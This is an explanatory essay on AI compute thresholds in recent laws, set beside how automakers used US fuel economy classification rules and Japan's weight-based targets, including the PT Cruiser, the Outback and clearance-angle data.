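# What fuel economy loopholes teach about designing compute thresholds in AI rules

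## How do fuel economy rules and AI compute thresholds decide who must do what?

Fuel economy standards set how far new vehicles must travel on a gallon of fuel. The United States has applied them since the 1970s through Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE), a programme that sets a required average for the vehicles each automaker sells. Compute thresholds in AI law are set amounts of calculation used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on safety duties that other developers do not have. The European Union, South Korea and three US states have enacted such thresholds since 2024.

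Fuel economy rules classify a vehicle as a passenger car or a light truck, and its class determines which standard applies. Under AI compute thresholds, the amount of compute used to train a model determines whether its developer must produce a risk assessment. In both cases, the maker controls much of what determines the category, such as the shape and size of a vehicle or the length of a training run. Automakers have had fifty years to use that control, while AI developers have had about two.

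### Separate standards for cars and light trucks

Congress created CAFE in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, in response to the Arab oil embargo. According to DieselNet's *USA*, a guide to the American rules, the car fleet averaged 13.6 miles per gallon (mpg) in 1974, and the first standards aimed to roughly double that, to 27.5 mpg, by 1985. Automakers came close, reaching 27.0 mpg. The car target stayed at 27.5 mpg through 2010.

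Light trucks, which include pickups, vans and many sport utility vehicles (SUVs), have had their own standard from the start, and it has been easier to meet than the one for cars. For model year 2016, regulators projected an average requirement of 37.8 mpg for cars and 28.8 mpg for light trucks. Under those averages, a vehicle that gets 32 mpg makes it harder for its maker to comply if it is classified as a car, but easier if it is classified as a truck.

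The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the standards, later began sorting vehicles by size as well. It started with light trucks, in rules for model years 2008 to 2011, and since model year 2011 it has based the target for every car and light truck on footprint, the wheelbase multiplied by the track width. Vehicles with larger footprints have lower mpg targets, with one curve for cars and another for light trucks. Economists call this an attribute-based standard, meaning one whose strictness depends on a feature, here size, other than the one the regulator wants to change.

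CAFE therefore has no single national number. In *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Model Years 2024-2026* (2022), NHTSA projected an industry average of roughly 49 mpg for model year 2026, but said that the actual standards are the footprint curves, so the average would vary with the mix of vehicles produced. An automaker that sells larger vehicles has a lower average to meet. Regulators set ambitious levels in 2012, loosened them in 2020 and tightened them again in 2022, but kept the curves throughout.

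### How an automaker's average works

NHTSA judges compliance on the fleet average, so no single vehicle has to meet its own target. The average is a harmonic mean. If a maker sells n₁ vehicles that get m₁ mpg, n₂ vehicles that get m₂ mpg, and so on, then:

fleet average = (n₁ + n₂ + …) ÷ (n₁/m₁ + n₂/m₂ + …)

If a maker sells 100 vehicles rated at 20 mpg and 100 rated at 40 mpg, the ordinary average of the two ratings is 30 mpg. But if every vehicle drives one mile, the 20 mpg vehicles burn 100/20 = 5 gallons and the 40 mpg vehicles burn 100/40 = 2.5 gallons. The fleet covers 200 miles on 7.5 gallons, which is 26.7 mpg.

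The formula gives less efficient vehicles more weight because they use more fuel, which is right for a programme meant to save oil. If the maker improves its 20 mpg vehicles to 25 mpg, the fleet average rises to 30.8 mpg. Adding the same 5 mpg to the 40 mpg vehicles raises it to only 27.7 mpg.

NHTSA calculates the average each maker must reach in the same way, from the footprint targets of the vehicles the maker sold, and it treats cars and light trucks as separate fleets. If the 20 mpg vehicles in the example are light trucks and the 40 mpg vehicles are cars, the combined average of 26.7 mpg has no legal role, because each fleet must meet its own standard. Classifying a vehicle as a car or a light truck therefore affects the averages of both fleets.

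### Counting the work of training

An AI model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, as it processes large amounts of text or other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each operation is called a FLOP, short for "floating-point operation", after the number format that most AI training uses.

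A similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, means a chip's speed, not a total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand A100s at full speed would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of full speed.

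Developers rarely need to count operations one by one. For language models of the usual design, the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A model with five times the parameters and twice the tokens needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

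For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count only the parameters in use. The formula also fits the main training run better than later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model produces practice answers and learns from their scores. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure training compute, but they think the exact choice of method is not critical because training compute has grown about fourfold every year. That is a fair point about trends, but it is less reassuring for a developer or regulator looking at a model within a few per cent of a legal threshold.

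### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted a test they could apply before anyone knew what a new model could do. A developer chooses both N and D, so it can estimate the total before training begins. Heim and Koessler add that the figure is inexpensive to calculate and that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check it without learning trade secrets. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small developers and falls on those that can afford compliance staff.

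Compute thresholds are useful to regulators only if training compute gives some indication of a model's danger. The connection starts with scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models trained with more compute have had lower loss, and models with lower loss have tended to have broader abilities. More able models can do more harm in the wrong hands, and more people come to depend on them. Each of these links is looser than the one before it. Heim and Koessler call compute a "crude proxy" for capability and a cruder one for risk. They would use a threshold only as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny. Tests of what those models can do would then determine which safeguards they need.

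California's legislators reached a similar position. The text of the state's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists qualities that a good definition of a covered model should have: developers should be able to tell before training whether they are covered, the determination should be simple, and outside parties should be able to verify it. Compute does well on all of these criteria. But the legislators also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation.

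Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to circumvent, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker and so less risky model. The history of fuel economy casts more doubt on this claim than on their other arguments for using compute. Their reasoning is sound if, as they specify, the model's architecture and training algorithm stay the same. They treat improvements in method as gradual progress across the field, not as a means of avoidance. Scaling laws cannot settle whether a developer could use such improvements to avoid the threshold.

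### The lines in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). It then counts as a model "with systemic risk", and its provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025), and enforcement started a year later. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict market access and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

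The three American state laws define a frontier model almost word for word the same way. SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all apply the term to a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. All three reserve their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", a category that also has a revenue threshold.

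According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments with lawmakers, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Most of SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, but its duties on safety frameworks and independent audits start later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted version kept the 10^26 threshold.

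South Korea uses the same number as one of three conditions. Under its AI Basic Act, a system must have used at least 10^26 FLOP in training, apply cutting-edge technology and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly, as Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains. The responsible ministry will generally hold off on investigations and fines for at least the first year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

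The oldest threshold in the table is no longer in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the figure of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Law | Compute line | What passing it triggers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
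| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports; for large frontier developers, also a published safety framework and risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports; large frontier developers also file a disclosure statement | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
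| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers | Enacted; most duties from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, with two further criteria | Risk assessment and a risk management system, with results submitted to the science ministry | In force since 22 January 2026; grace period on fines |
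| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Notice to the government, safety test results, report on security of the model's parameters | Revoked January 2025 |

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers far more models than one of 10^26. Rijo cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, however, it increases tenfold, the difference between the two thresholds, in about twenty months.

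### Notches, bunching, gaming and drift

A notch is a point where a small change in a measured quantity causes a jump in legal duty or cost. SB 53 has one at 10^26 operations. A developer that has trained a single model, with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If it had planned and trained the model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, it would have neither duty. The boundary between passenger car and light truck is also a notch. On the sloping part of a footprint curve, by contrast, a slightly larger vehicle gets only a slightly easier target.

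Notches tend to produce bunching, an unusual pile-up of products or firms just on the favourable side of the notch. Economists detect it by comparing the number they find there with the number they would expect from the rest of the distribution. This method needs many observations. Automakers sell hundreds of vehicle models, and researchers know the weight and dimensions of each. There are only a few dozen large AI models, and many developers do not disclose their compute, so three or four models just under a threshold could be a coincidence.

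Gaming here means lawfully changing a product, label or company structure to get easier treatment without serving the rule's purpose. An automaker that fits a more efficient engine is complying. One that redesigns a car so that it qualifies as a light truck is gaming, and one that reports false test results is committing fraud. Compliance and gaming are hard to tell apart because the redesign may also please buyers, and a company seldom has to explain which reason came first.

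Drift occurs when changes in technology make a threshold less accurate, even though no one is trying to avoid it. CAFE's laboratory test is a good example. In the 1970s, the test reflected fuel use on the road reasonably well. Vehicles and driving habits have since changed, but the compliance test has stayed much the same, and according to DieselNet, its results are now about 20 to 30% above real-world fuel economy.

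A fixed compute threshold can cover more or fewer models over time. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross the threshold, including some whose models are well behind the best. As methods improve, developers need less compute for the same ability, so models that would once have been above the threshold fall below it. In late 2026 Anthropic published figures on its Claude models that bear on this second possibility. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post of 5 December, includes the company's statement and a clarification from a staff member. According to these, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later training stages, and many used considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability.

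A capable model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could be the result of better methods or of a decision to stay under the threshold, and the compute figures alone can't show which. Nothing in Anthropic's statement points to such a decision. The statement also doesn't establish that every frontier model is below the threshold. As one reply to the post observed, "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP while arguing against a proposed American threshold of 10^25. That was a round number in a political dispute, and Anthropic's account of its own models deserves more weight.

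### What the rule measures, and what it demands

A compute rule can apply to one model, to one developer or to a developer's total computing, and the choice affects which ways of avoiding the rule are worth trying. The EU's threshold applies to the compute that went into each model, so a company can have one model above it and ten below. A rule for developers depends on facts about the whole company, such as its revenue. The American state laws combine the two, since a company becomes a large frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and also has enough revenue.

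No law in the table regulates a developer's total computing. Executive Order 14110 came closest, by separately requiring owners to report computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever they used them for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes going much further. AI companies would disclose how they divide all their computing between uses such as serving customers, safety research and developing more capable models, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Companies would then have to shift computing away from capability development, and Larsen and Dean model a cap of 15%.

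CAFE also uses two units, classifying vehicles individually but measuring compliance by company. A decision about one vehicle model can therefore make it easier or harder for the automaker to comply with the rest of its vehicles. A per-model compute threshold doesn't link models in this way, so a developer cannot offset a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP with several small ones.

A more basic difference is that a fuel economy standard sets a performance target, while most compute thresholds only determine which developers are covered. A vehicle that moves into an easier class still has a target to meet. Developers covered by a compute threshold usually have to meet disclosure and procedural requirements instead. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California,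 a developer may train a model of any size if it publishes what the law requires and follows its own framework.

A line at 10^26 FLOP is therefore more like the boundary between cars and light trucks than like the old target of 27.5 mpg. It is a sharper boundary, because a developer with no model above it is exempt from all the main duties of the law. The exception is Larsen and Dean's proposal to cap the share of computing that goes to capability development. Like a CAFE target, the cap would apply to each company's activities as a whole.

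## How did so many passenger vehicles come to be counted as light trucks?

Congress wanted separate fuel economy standards for vehicles that carry people and for vehicles that haul goods or drive off road. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to redraw the boundary, reports that light trucks grew from 19.3% of the market in 1975 to 64.7%. It also reports that most of them cannot realistically drive off road and have little value for moving cargo. They qualify because the legal test depends on features that a designer can add to a family vehicle, such as a third row of seats or a few centimetres of ground clearance.

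### The legal test

The law defines a light truck, formally a "non-passenger automobile", as any automobile that is not a passenger automobile. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Automobile* defines an automobile as a four-wheeled road vehicle with a gross weight rating below 10,000 lb that is not a work truck. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Passenger automobile* defines a passenger automobile as one built primarily to carry up to ten people and not capable of off-highway operation.

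The word "primarily" gave NHTSA trouble from the start. If it meant "substantially", the agency reasoned in 1977, almost every vehicle would be a car, because almost every vehicle carries passengers. NHTSA read it as "chiefly" instead and drew up a list of features that would show some other chief purpose. The list survives, with changes, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-passenger automobile*. As of July 2026, a vehicle was a light truck if it could do any one of the following:

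- carry more than ten people
- provide temporary living quarters
- carry goods on an open bed
- offer more space for cargo than for passengers
- turn into a cargo carrier, if it has at least three rows of seats as standard and the rear seats fold away or come out to leave a flat floor

Pickups pass on the open bed and cargo vans on cargo space. Minivans and many large SUVs pass on the folding seats.

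A vehicle that fails all five can still qualify as capable of off-highway operation, but it must have four-wheel drive or a gross vehicle weight rating above 6,000 lb. Congress decided that four-wheel drive alone was not enough and required another significant off-road feature, which it left NHTSA to choose. The agency chose high ground clearance, which a vehicle has if it meets four of five measurements.

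| Feature | Requirement | What a designer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Three rows as standard, with a flat floor when the rear seats are away | Add a small third row; reshape the floor |
| Drive or weight | Four-wheel drive, or a rating above 6,000 lb | Fit all-wheel drive; raise the rating |
| Approach angle | At least 28 degrees | Raise or shorten the nose |
| Breakover angle | At least 14 degrees | Raise the body; shorten the wheelbase |
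| Departure angle | At least 20 degrees | Raise or shorten the tail |
| Running clearance | At least 20 cm | Raise the suspension; fit larger tyres |
| Axle clearance | At least 18 cm, front and rear | Fit larger tyres; change the axle design |

The approach angle is the angle between the ground and a line that touches the front tyre and the underside of the nose. It limits how steep an obstacle the vehicle can meet without scraping. The departure angle is the same measure at the rear, and the breakover angle limits how sharp a ridge the vehicle can cross without scraping its middle.

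Some of these requirements are easier to meet than they look. Many crossovers, which are SUVs built like cars, without a pickup's separate frame, offer all-wheel drive for wet or snowy roads, and NHTSA treats it as four-wheel drive. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines the weight rating as the loaded weight that the manufacturer specifies, not the vehicle's empty weight, so a maker can raise it with stronger springs, brakes and tyres while adding little to the body.

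Most modern vehicles can meet the axle clearance requirement with almost no extra effort. It mainly constrains vehicles with solid axles, whose gears sit in a housing that hangs low between the wheels. NHTSA explains that on vehicles with independent suspension, running clearance is effectively the only vertical measurement that matters. A crossover with 20 cm of running clearance therefore usually meets the axle requirement too. It then needs to meet only two of the three angle requirements, and its designer can choose which two.

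### The PT Cruiser, the Outback and the heaviest SUVs

Chrysler introduced the PT Cruiser, a small, tall, front-wheel-drive hatchback, for model year 2001. The seating test at the time required only that the seats come out with simple tools and leave a flat floor, with no need for a third row. The PT Cruiser's rear seats met this test, so it counted as a light truck.

That helped Chrysler because the PT Cruiser's fuel economy fell between the two standards, which were 27.5 mpg for cars and 20.7 mpg for light trucks. Suppose a maker sells 900,000 light trucks that average 20.4 mpg, below the standard. If it adds 100,000 small vehicles that get 25 mpg and count as light trucks, the truck average rises to 20.8 mpg and the fleet complies. If the same small vehicles counted as cars instead, adding them to 900,000 cars that average 27.8 mpg would lower the car average to 27.49 mpg, just short of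 the standard.

The PT Cruiser is often cited as a car designed to count as a light truck, but the evidence that Chrysler intended this is circumstantial. Its removable seats matched the regulation, and Chrysler sold many pickups, minivans and Jeeps, whose average fuel economy it needed to raise. Yet removable seats are also useful in a small hatchback, and Chrysler could have chosen them for that reason alone.

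The PT Cruiser clearly shows a gap between the wording of the rule and the reason for it. NHTSA had explained in 1977 that removable seats alone did not make a passenger van a truck; such vans also shared their chassis, springs and suspension with cargo vans. But the regulation mentioned only the seats, so a hatchback with no cargo version could count as a light truck.

Subaru used the off-road route to have the Outback, an all-wheel-drive car sold as a wagon and a sedan, counted as a light truck. For model year 2005 it raised the car's running clearance from about 18.5 cm to more than 20 cm, a small change that carried it over the published threshold. The Outback then faced the light truck standard of 21.0 mpg instead of the 27.5 mpg standard for cars. The New York Times reported in January 2004, before the new model went on sale, that Subaru was making the changes to qualify for the truck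 class, largely to avoid the stricter fuel economy and pollution rules for cars. Buyers may well have liked the extra height too, since Subaru had always sold the Outback on its ruggedness.

The heaviest SUVs were exempt from CAFE. For decades the programme covered only vehicles with a gross weight rating of up to 8,500 lb, on the assumption that anything heavier was a working vehicle. The Ford Excursion and the Hummer H2 were both above that limit, so they had no fuel economy target and did not count in their makers' averages. The H2's rating was 8,600 lb, which looks suspicious because makers set this rating themselves. However, both models used parts from heavy-duty pickups that were already over the limit, and their makers may have wanted the size and towing ability anyway. Of the three cases, this one has the largest gain per vehicle but the weakest evidence that the rule determined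 the design.

NHTSA closed this loophole in 2006, but the change took effect only from model year 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Light truck* (2007) adds "medium-duty passenger vehicles", a class that covers heavy SUVs rated up to 10,000 lb, to the programme from that year. By then, Ford had stopped making the Excursion and General Motors had stopped making the H2.

### High clearance, low noses

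Four models are a small sample of a market of hundreds, but NHTSA's proposal contains much broader evidence from the model year 2024 fleet. Automakers generally report only enough data to show that a vehicle qualifies as a truck, so the agency filled the gaps from owner's manuals, brochures and specification sheets. It then identified the vehicles that qualified through the off-road route and met exactly four of the five clearance measurements.

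Of these, 98.9% failed on the approach angle. The other 1.1% were all sold under one model name. About two-thirds had an approach angle below 20 degrees, against a requirement of 28, and NHTSA found angles as low as 14. Every vehicle in this group misses one measurement by definition, and in nearly all of them makers gave up the one that conflicts most with a low, aerodynamic nose. The misses would be spread more evenly if makers were indifferent about which measurement to give up. NHTSA also considers the approach angle the most important measurement for real off-road use, since a vehicle that cannot get its nose over an obstacle cannot benefit from its other clearances. Vehicles built for rough ground, such as the Jeep Wrangler and Ford Bronco, have high approach angles.

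NHTSA concluded that makers gave these vehicles the other clearances for the "sole purpose" of placing them in the truck fleet. The figures show convincingly that most of these vehicles are not serious off-roaders, but they don't show that this was the makers' only purpose. Drivers also like to sit high and to clear snow and kerbs, and a maker serving those tastes would build similar vehicles. A stronger test would be to check for bunching in running clearance, with many models at 20 or 21 cm and few at 19.

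NHTSA's own account also allows that demand may have played a part. In its discussion of ground clearance, the agency says that consumers took to tall passenger vehicles, makers struggled to meet the car standard with them, and the makers then added clearance so the vehicles would count as trucks. In the proposal's introduction, it says that the separate standards led makers to reshape the market and almost eliminate the station wagon, in favour of minivans and crossovers with easier targets. Both accounts can be partly true, but they differ greatly in how much they blame the rules. NHTSA also had a reason to stress the rules' distortion of the market, since it was arguing for weaker standards in the same document.

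### How much of the shift did the rules cause?

The clearance data are good evidence that the rules influenced vehicle design, but much weaker evidence that the rules caused Americans to buy SUVs instead of sedans.

According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), trucks fell from 19.3% of new vehicles in model year 1975 to about 17% in 1980, then rose to about 48% in 2004. Their share dropped to about 33% in 2009 and has been above 60% since 2021. NHTSA's most recent figure is 64.7%, although elsewhere in the proposal the agency says 68% of the fleet meets the definition. These shares are based on legal class rather than body shape. A two-row crossover with front-wheel drive usually counts as a car, while the all-wheel-drive version of the same model may count as a truck.

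Light trucks had an easier standard throughout this period, so the standard cannot explain why their share fell by 15 percentage points between 2004 and 2009. Petrol prices and the recession are better explanations. Prices peaked in 2008, and buyers moved to smaller vehicles. The long rise in light trucks' share after 2012 is harder to interpret because several causes pushed in the same direction. Petrol became much cheaper after 2014, crossovers improved, and fuel economy standards tightened, which made classifying vehicles as trucks more valuable to makers that struggled to meet the car standard.

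Trade and tax rules also favoured trucks. The United States has charged a 25% tariff on imported pickups and cargo vans since the 1960s, against 2.5% on cars for most of that time. The tariff protected Detroit carmakers' pickups from foreign competition and made them very profitable. Those profits helped fund the SUVs that the companies built on pickup frames in the 1990s. The tariff explains less of the later success of crossovers, because imported SUVs with ordinary passenger seating were generally charged the car rate. The federal gas guzzler tax, enacted in 1978, applies to inefficient cars but exempts light trucks. A study that attributed the truck class's whole advantage to CAFE would therefore mistake the effects of this tax for effects of CAFE.

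The National Research Council weighed these causes in its 2002 review of CAFE. It accepted that the easier truck standard had encouraged makers to promote minivans and SUVs over wagons and large cars, but it thought other factors were at least as important. This was an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and it came before the crossover boom. In 2025 NHTSA took a similar position, writing that "multiple factors" had probably contributed and naming its own classification criteria as one of them. The evidence supports calling the rules a real but partial cause of the shift, but it is not enough to quantify their share.

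### Redrawing the boundary

NHTSA tightened the definition in the 2000s. After model year 2011, removable seats were no longer enough to make a vehicle a truck, and folding seats have since counted only if the vehicle has a third row. A hatchback like the PT Cruiser would now count as a car. Makers had also been classifying two-wheel-drive SUVs as trucks when the same model was available with four-wheel drive. From model year 2011, each vehicle had to have four-wheel drive itself or be rated above 6,000 lb, which moved more than a million SUVs a year into the car fleet.

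The change removed one anomaly, but a crossover can now qualify for the class with the easier standard by having all-wheel drive, which adds weight and usually increases fuel use.

NHTSA considered further changes in 2010 and 2012 and decided to wait. It acknowledged that automakers might redesign vehicles to move them into the truck fleet, but wrote that "no one can predict with certainty how the market will change". The truck share then rose steadily for more than a decade.

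The agency returned to the question in its December 2025 proposal, which contained four changes to the test, all from model year 2028:

- Axle clearance would no longer count.
- Vehicles on the off-road route would have to meet all four remaining measurements, including the 28-degree approach angle.
- The folding-seat route would close.
- Vehicles could instead qualify through a "light-duty work factor", a weighted sum of how much they can carry and how much they can tow.

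S&P Global expected that removing the folding-seat route would reclassify minivans, and probably most three-row SUVs with car-like construction, as cars unless they met another criterion for light trucks. NHTSA's legal argument was that a third row indicates the opposite of what the old test assumed, since people buy extra seats to carry more passengers. It also argued that the features manufacturers were adding to meet the definition raised costs, reduced fuel economy and made vehicles look alike.

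The agency's administrator signed the final rule on 25 September 2026. NHTSA confirms in the summary of *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) that it amended vehicle classification, but it does not list the new criteria there. Cuccio (2026), in *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule*, reports that the rule changes the definition of a light truck and will reclassify some of today's trucks as cars. The four changes above are a guide to what NHTSA adopted, but the final criteria may differ from them, as other parts of the rule differ from the proposal. For example, the agency had projected an industry average of 34.5 mpg for model year 2031, and the final figure is 34.9 mpg, according to NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026).

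Reclassifying crossovers as cars would tighten the rules for them if the car standard stayed the same, but NHTSA proposed to redraw the standards around the new fleets at the same time. Suppose a maker sells equal numbers of cars at 40 mpg, crossovers at 30 mpg and pickups at 20 mpg. With the crossovers counted as trucks, the car fleet averages 40 mpg and the truck fleet 24 mpg. Counting them as cars lowers the car average to 34.3 mpg and the truck average to 20 mpg, although the vehicles are the same and the maker's overall average is still 27.7 mpg. If regulators lower both standards to match, no vehicle has to improve.

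Attorneys general from 21 states and the District of Columbia, joined by four cities, opposed the whole plan, including this part. In the California Attorney General's *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), they argued that reclassification "unnecessarily reduces stringency" and asked NHTSA to keep the existing standards. NHTSA agreed that both fleets would have lower averages, and said it had adjusted the footprint curves to account for this. The dispute is therefore more about how far the standards should fall when minivans are reclassified as cars than about whether minivans are cars.

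Moving the boundary also leaves a gap between the standards for cars and light trucks. The proposal's starting points for model year 2022 were 36 mpg for cars and 27.7 mpg for light trucks, according to *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards* (Fletcher, Levick and colleagues, 2026). Having a vehicle classified as a light truck is worth less to makers for now, because Congress cut the penalty for missing the standards to zero in 2025. If a later Congress restores the penalty, makers will again have a reason to look for the cheapest way to make their vehicles qualify as light trucks.

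The work factor could create a loophole. NHTSA intended it as a measure of performance, so automakers could choose how to meet it. But many SUVs have an optional towing package, and the agency noted that these packages barely affect fuel economy. A package may be little more than a hitch and wiring, or it may include better cooling and suspension. Under the proposal, a vehicle would have to meet the criteria in every configuration on sale. NHTSA assumed that automakers would therefore make the towing equipment standard wherever it was enough to qualify a vehicle as a truck.

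## Did size and weight classes make vehicles bigger?

CAFE rewards redesigns within each class as well as across the boundary between cars and light trucks, because a vehicle with a larger footprint has an easier target. Japan has set easier targets for heavier cars since 1979, and economists have strong evidence that automakers there made cars heavier to qualify for them. The evidence for the United States is weaker. Simulations predicted that footprint targets would make vehicles larger, but the average footprint has grown by only about 4%.

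### Why regulators chose footprint

Before footprint targets, a single standard of 27.5 mpg applied to cars of every size. An automaker could raise its average mpg by making cars smaller and lighter, or by cutting the price of small cars to sell more of them. According to Resources' *How much do regulations for fuel economy and emissions incentivize the production of larger vehicles*, the Department of Transportation worried that smaller vehicles were less safe in a crash. A footprint curve removes much of the reward for selling small cars, because their higher targets raise the average their maker must reach.

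A single standard also demands more from companies that specialise in large vehicles. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) compares two cars from 2012, a Volkswagen Jetta and a larger Honda Accord with a 3.5-litre engine. The Accord would have to improve much more than the Jetta to meet a single standard, but both would have to improve by about the same amount to meet their footprint targets. Some critics concluded that the United States had chosen footprint to favour Detroit, whose companies make many of the largest vehicles. *Bad policy ideas that refuse to die*, a blog post from the ICCT, a clean transport research group, rejects that explanation.

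In 2007 Congress required fuel economy standards to be based on a vehicle attribute and expressed as a mathematical function, and NHTSA used footprint as the attribute. The agency preferred footprint to weight partly for safety reasons. Resources' *Research questions for the midterm CAFE review* explains that the agency's analysis found that making a vehicle lighter does not increase the risk of deaths if its footprint stays the same. Under a footprint standard, an automaker can save fuel by cutting weight without facing a harder target. Footprint is also harder to manipulate than weight, because an automaker can add weight with extra equipment but usually has to change the vehicle's basic structure to lengthen the wheelbase or widen the track.

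The safety argument is incomplete because a larger, heavier vehicle protects its own occupants better but is more dangerous to everyone else on the road. Ito and Sallee cite a model by the economist Mark Jacobsen in which the two effects roughly cancel out under footprint standards.

### How the curve works

Each footprint curve is a straight line when fuel use is in gallons per mile. For cars in model year 2026, the curve that NHTSA adopted in 2022 was approximately:

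target in mpg = 1 ÷ (0.000335 × footprint in square feet + 0.0012)

This formula applies to cars with footprints between 41 and 56 square feet. All smaller cars have a target of 67 mpg, and all larger ones have a target of 50 mpg. An extra square foot lowers the target by about 1.5 mpg at the small end of that range and by about 0.8 mpg at the large end. NHTSA's 2026 rule weakened the standards but kept the footprint curves.

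The 2013 Honda Fit measures about 4.8 by 8.2 feet between its wheels, for a footprint of 39 square feet. Its target on this curve would be 67 mpg. If a five-seat hatchback of that size can reach about 44 mpg without a hybrid engine, it falls 23 mpg short. At the former fine of $17 for each 0.1 mpg, a company that sold nothing else would owe 230 × $17 = $3,910 per car. Honda sells many other models, so one more Fit would affect its costs less, by an amount that depends on the rest of its fleet.

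A crossover with a footprint of 46 square feet would have a target of about 60 mpg as a car and 49 mpg as a light truck. The larger footprint would lower the target by 7 mpg from the Fit's, and classification as a truck would lower it by another 11. Honda replaced the Fit with a larger crossover, the HR-V, in its American range, but it dropped the Fit after model year 2020, before NHTSA had set the 67 mpg target. The calculation therefore doesn't explain Honda's decision, but it does show how little reason a maker had to introduce another small petrol car.

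### Japan's weight steps

Japan's targets fall in steps as weight increases. Under the standards for 2010, a car weighing 1,510 kg had a target of 13 km per litre (about 31 mpg), while one weighing 1,520 kg had a target of only 10.5 km per litre (about 25 mpg). The target then stayed the same up to the next threshold, at 1,770 kg. A maker with a car just below a threshold could get a much lower target by adding a little weight, but had no reason to add more once the car was over it.

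Ito and Sallee looked for this behaviour in government records of new vehicles sold from 2001 to 2013. The records list roughly 1,200 to 1,700 model configurations a year, with separate entries for different engines or transmissions in the same model. They sorted the configurations into 10 kg bins and found more than twice as many at each threshold as at nearby weights. When Japan introduced new standards with different thresholds in 2009, the clusters moved to the new thresholds. Buyers' tastes are unlikely to have changed in step with the regulations, so they probably don't explain clusters at weights such as 1,520 kg.

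Ito and Sallee estimated how many cars had gained weight by fitting a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the thresholds, and treating any cars above the curve in those bins as excess. The excess cars must have come from lighter weights, so the economists raised the curve below each threshold until its total matched the actual number of cars. They assumed that no car had moved up by more than one step, which probably makes their estimates of the added weight too low.

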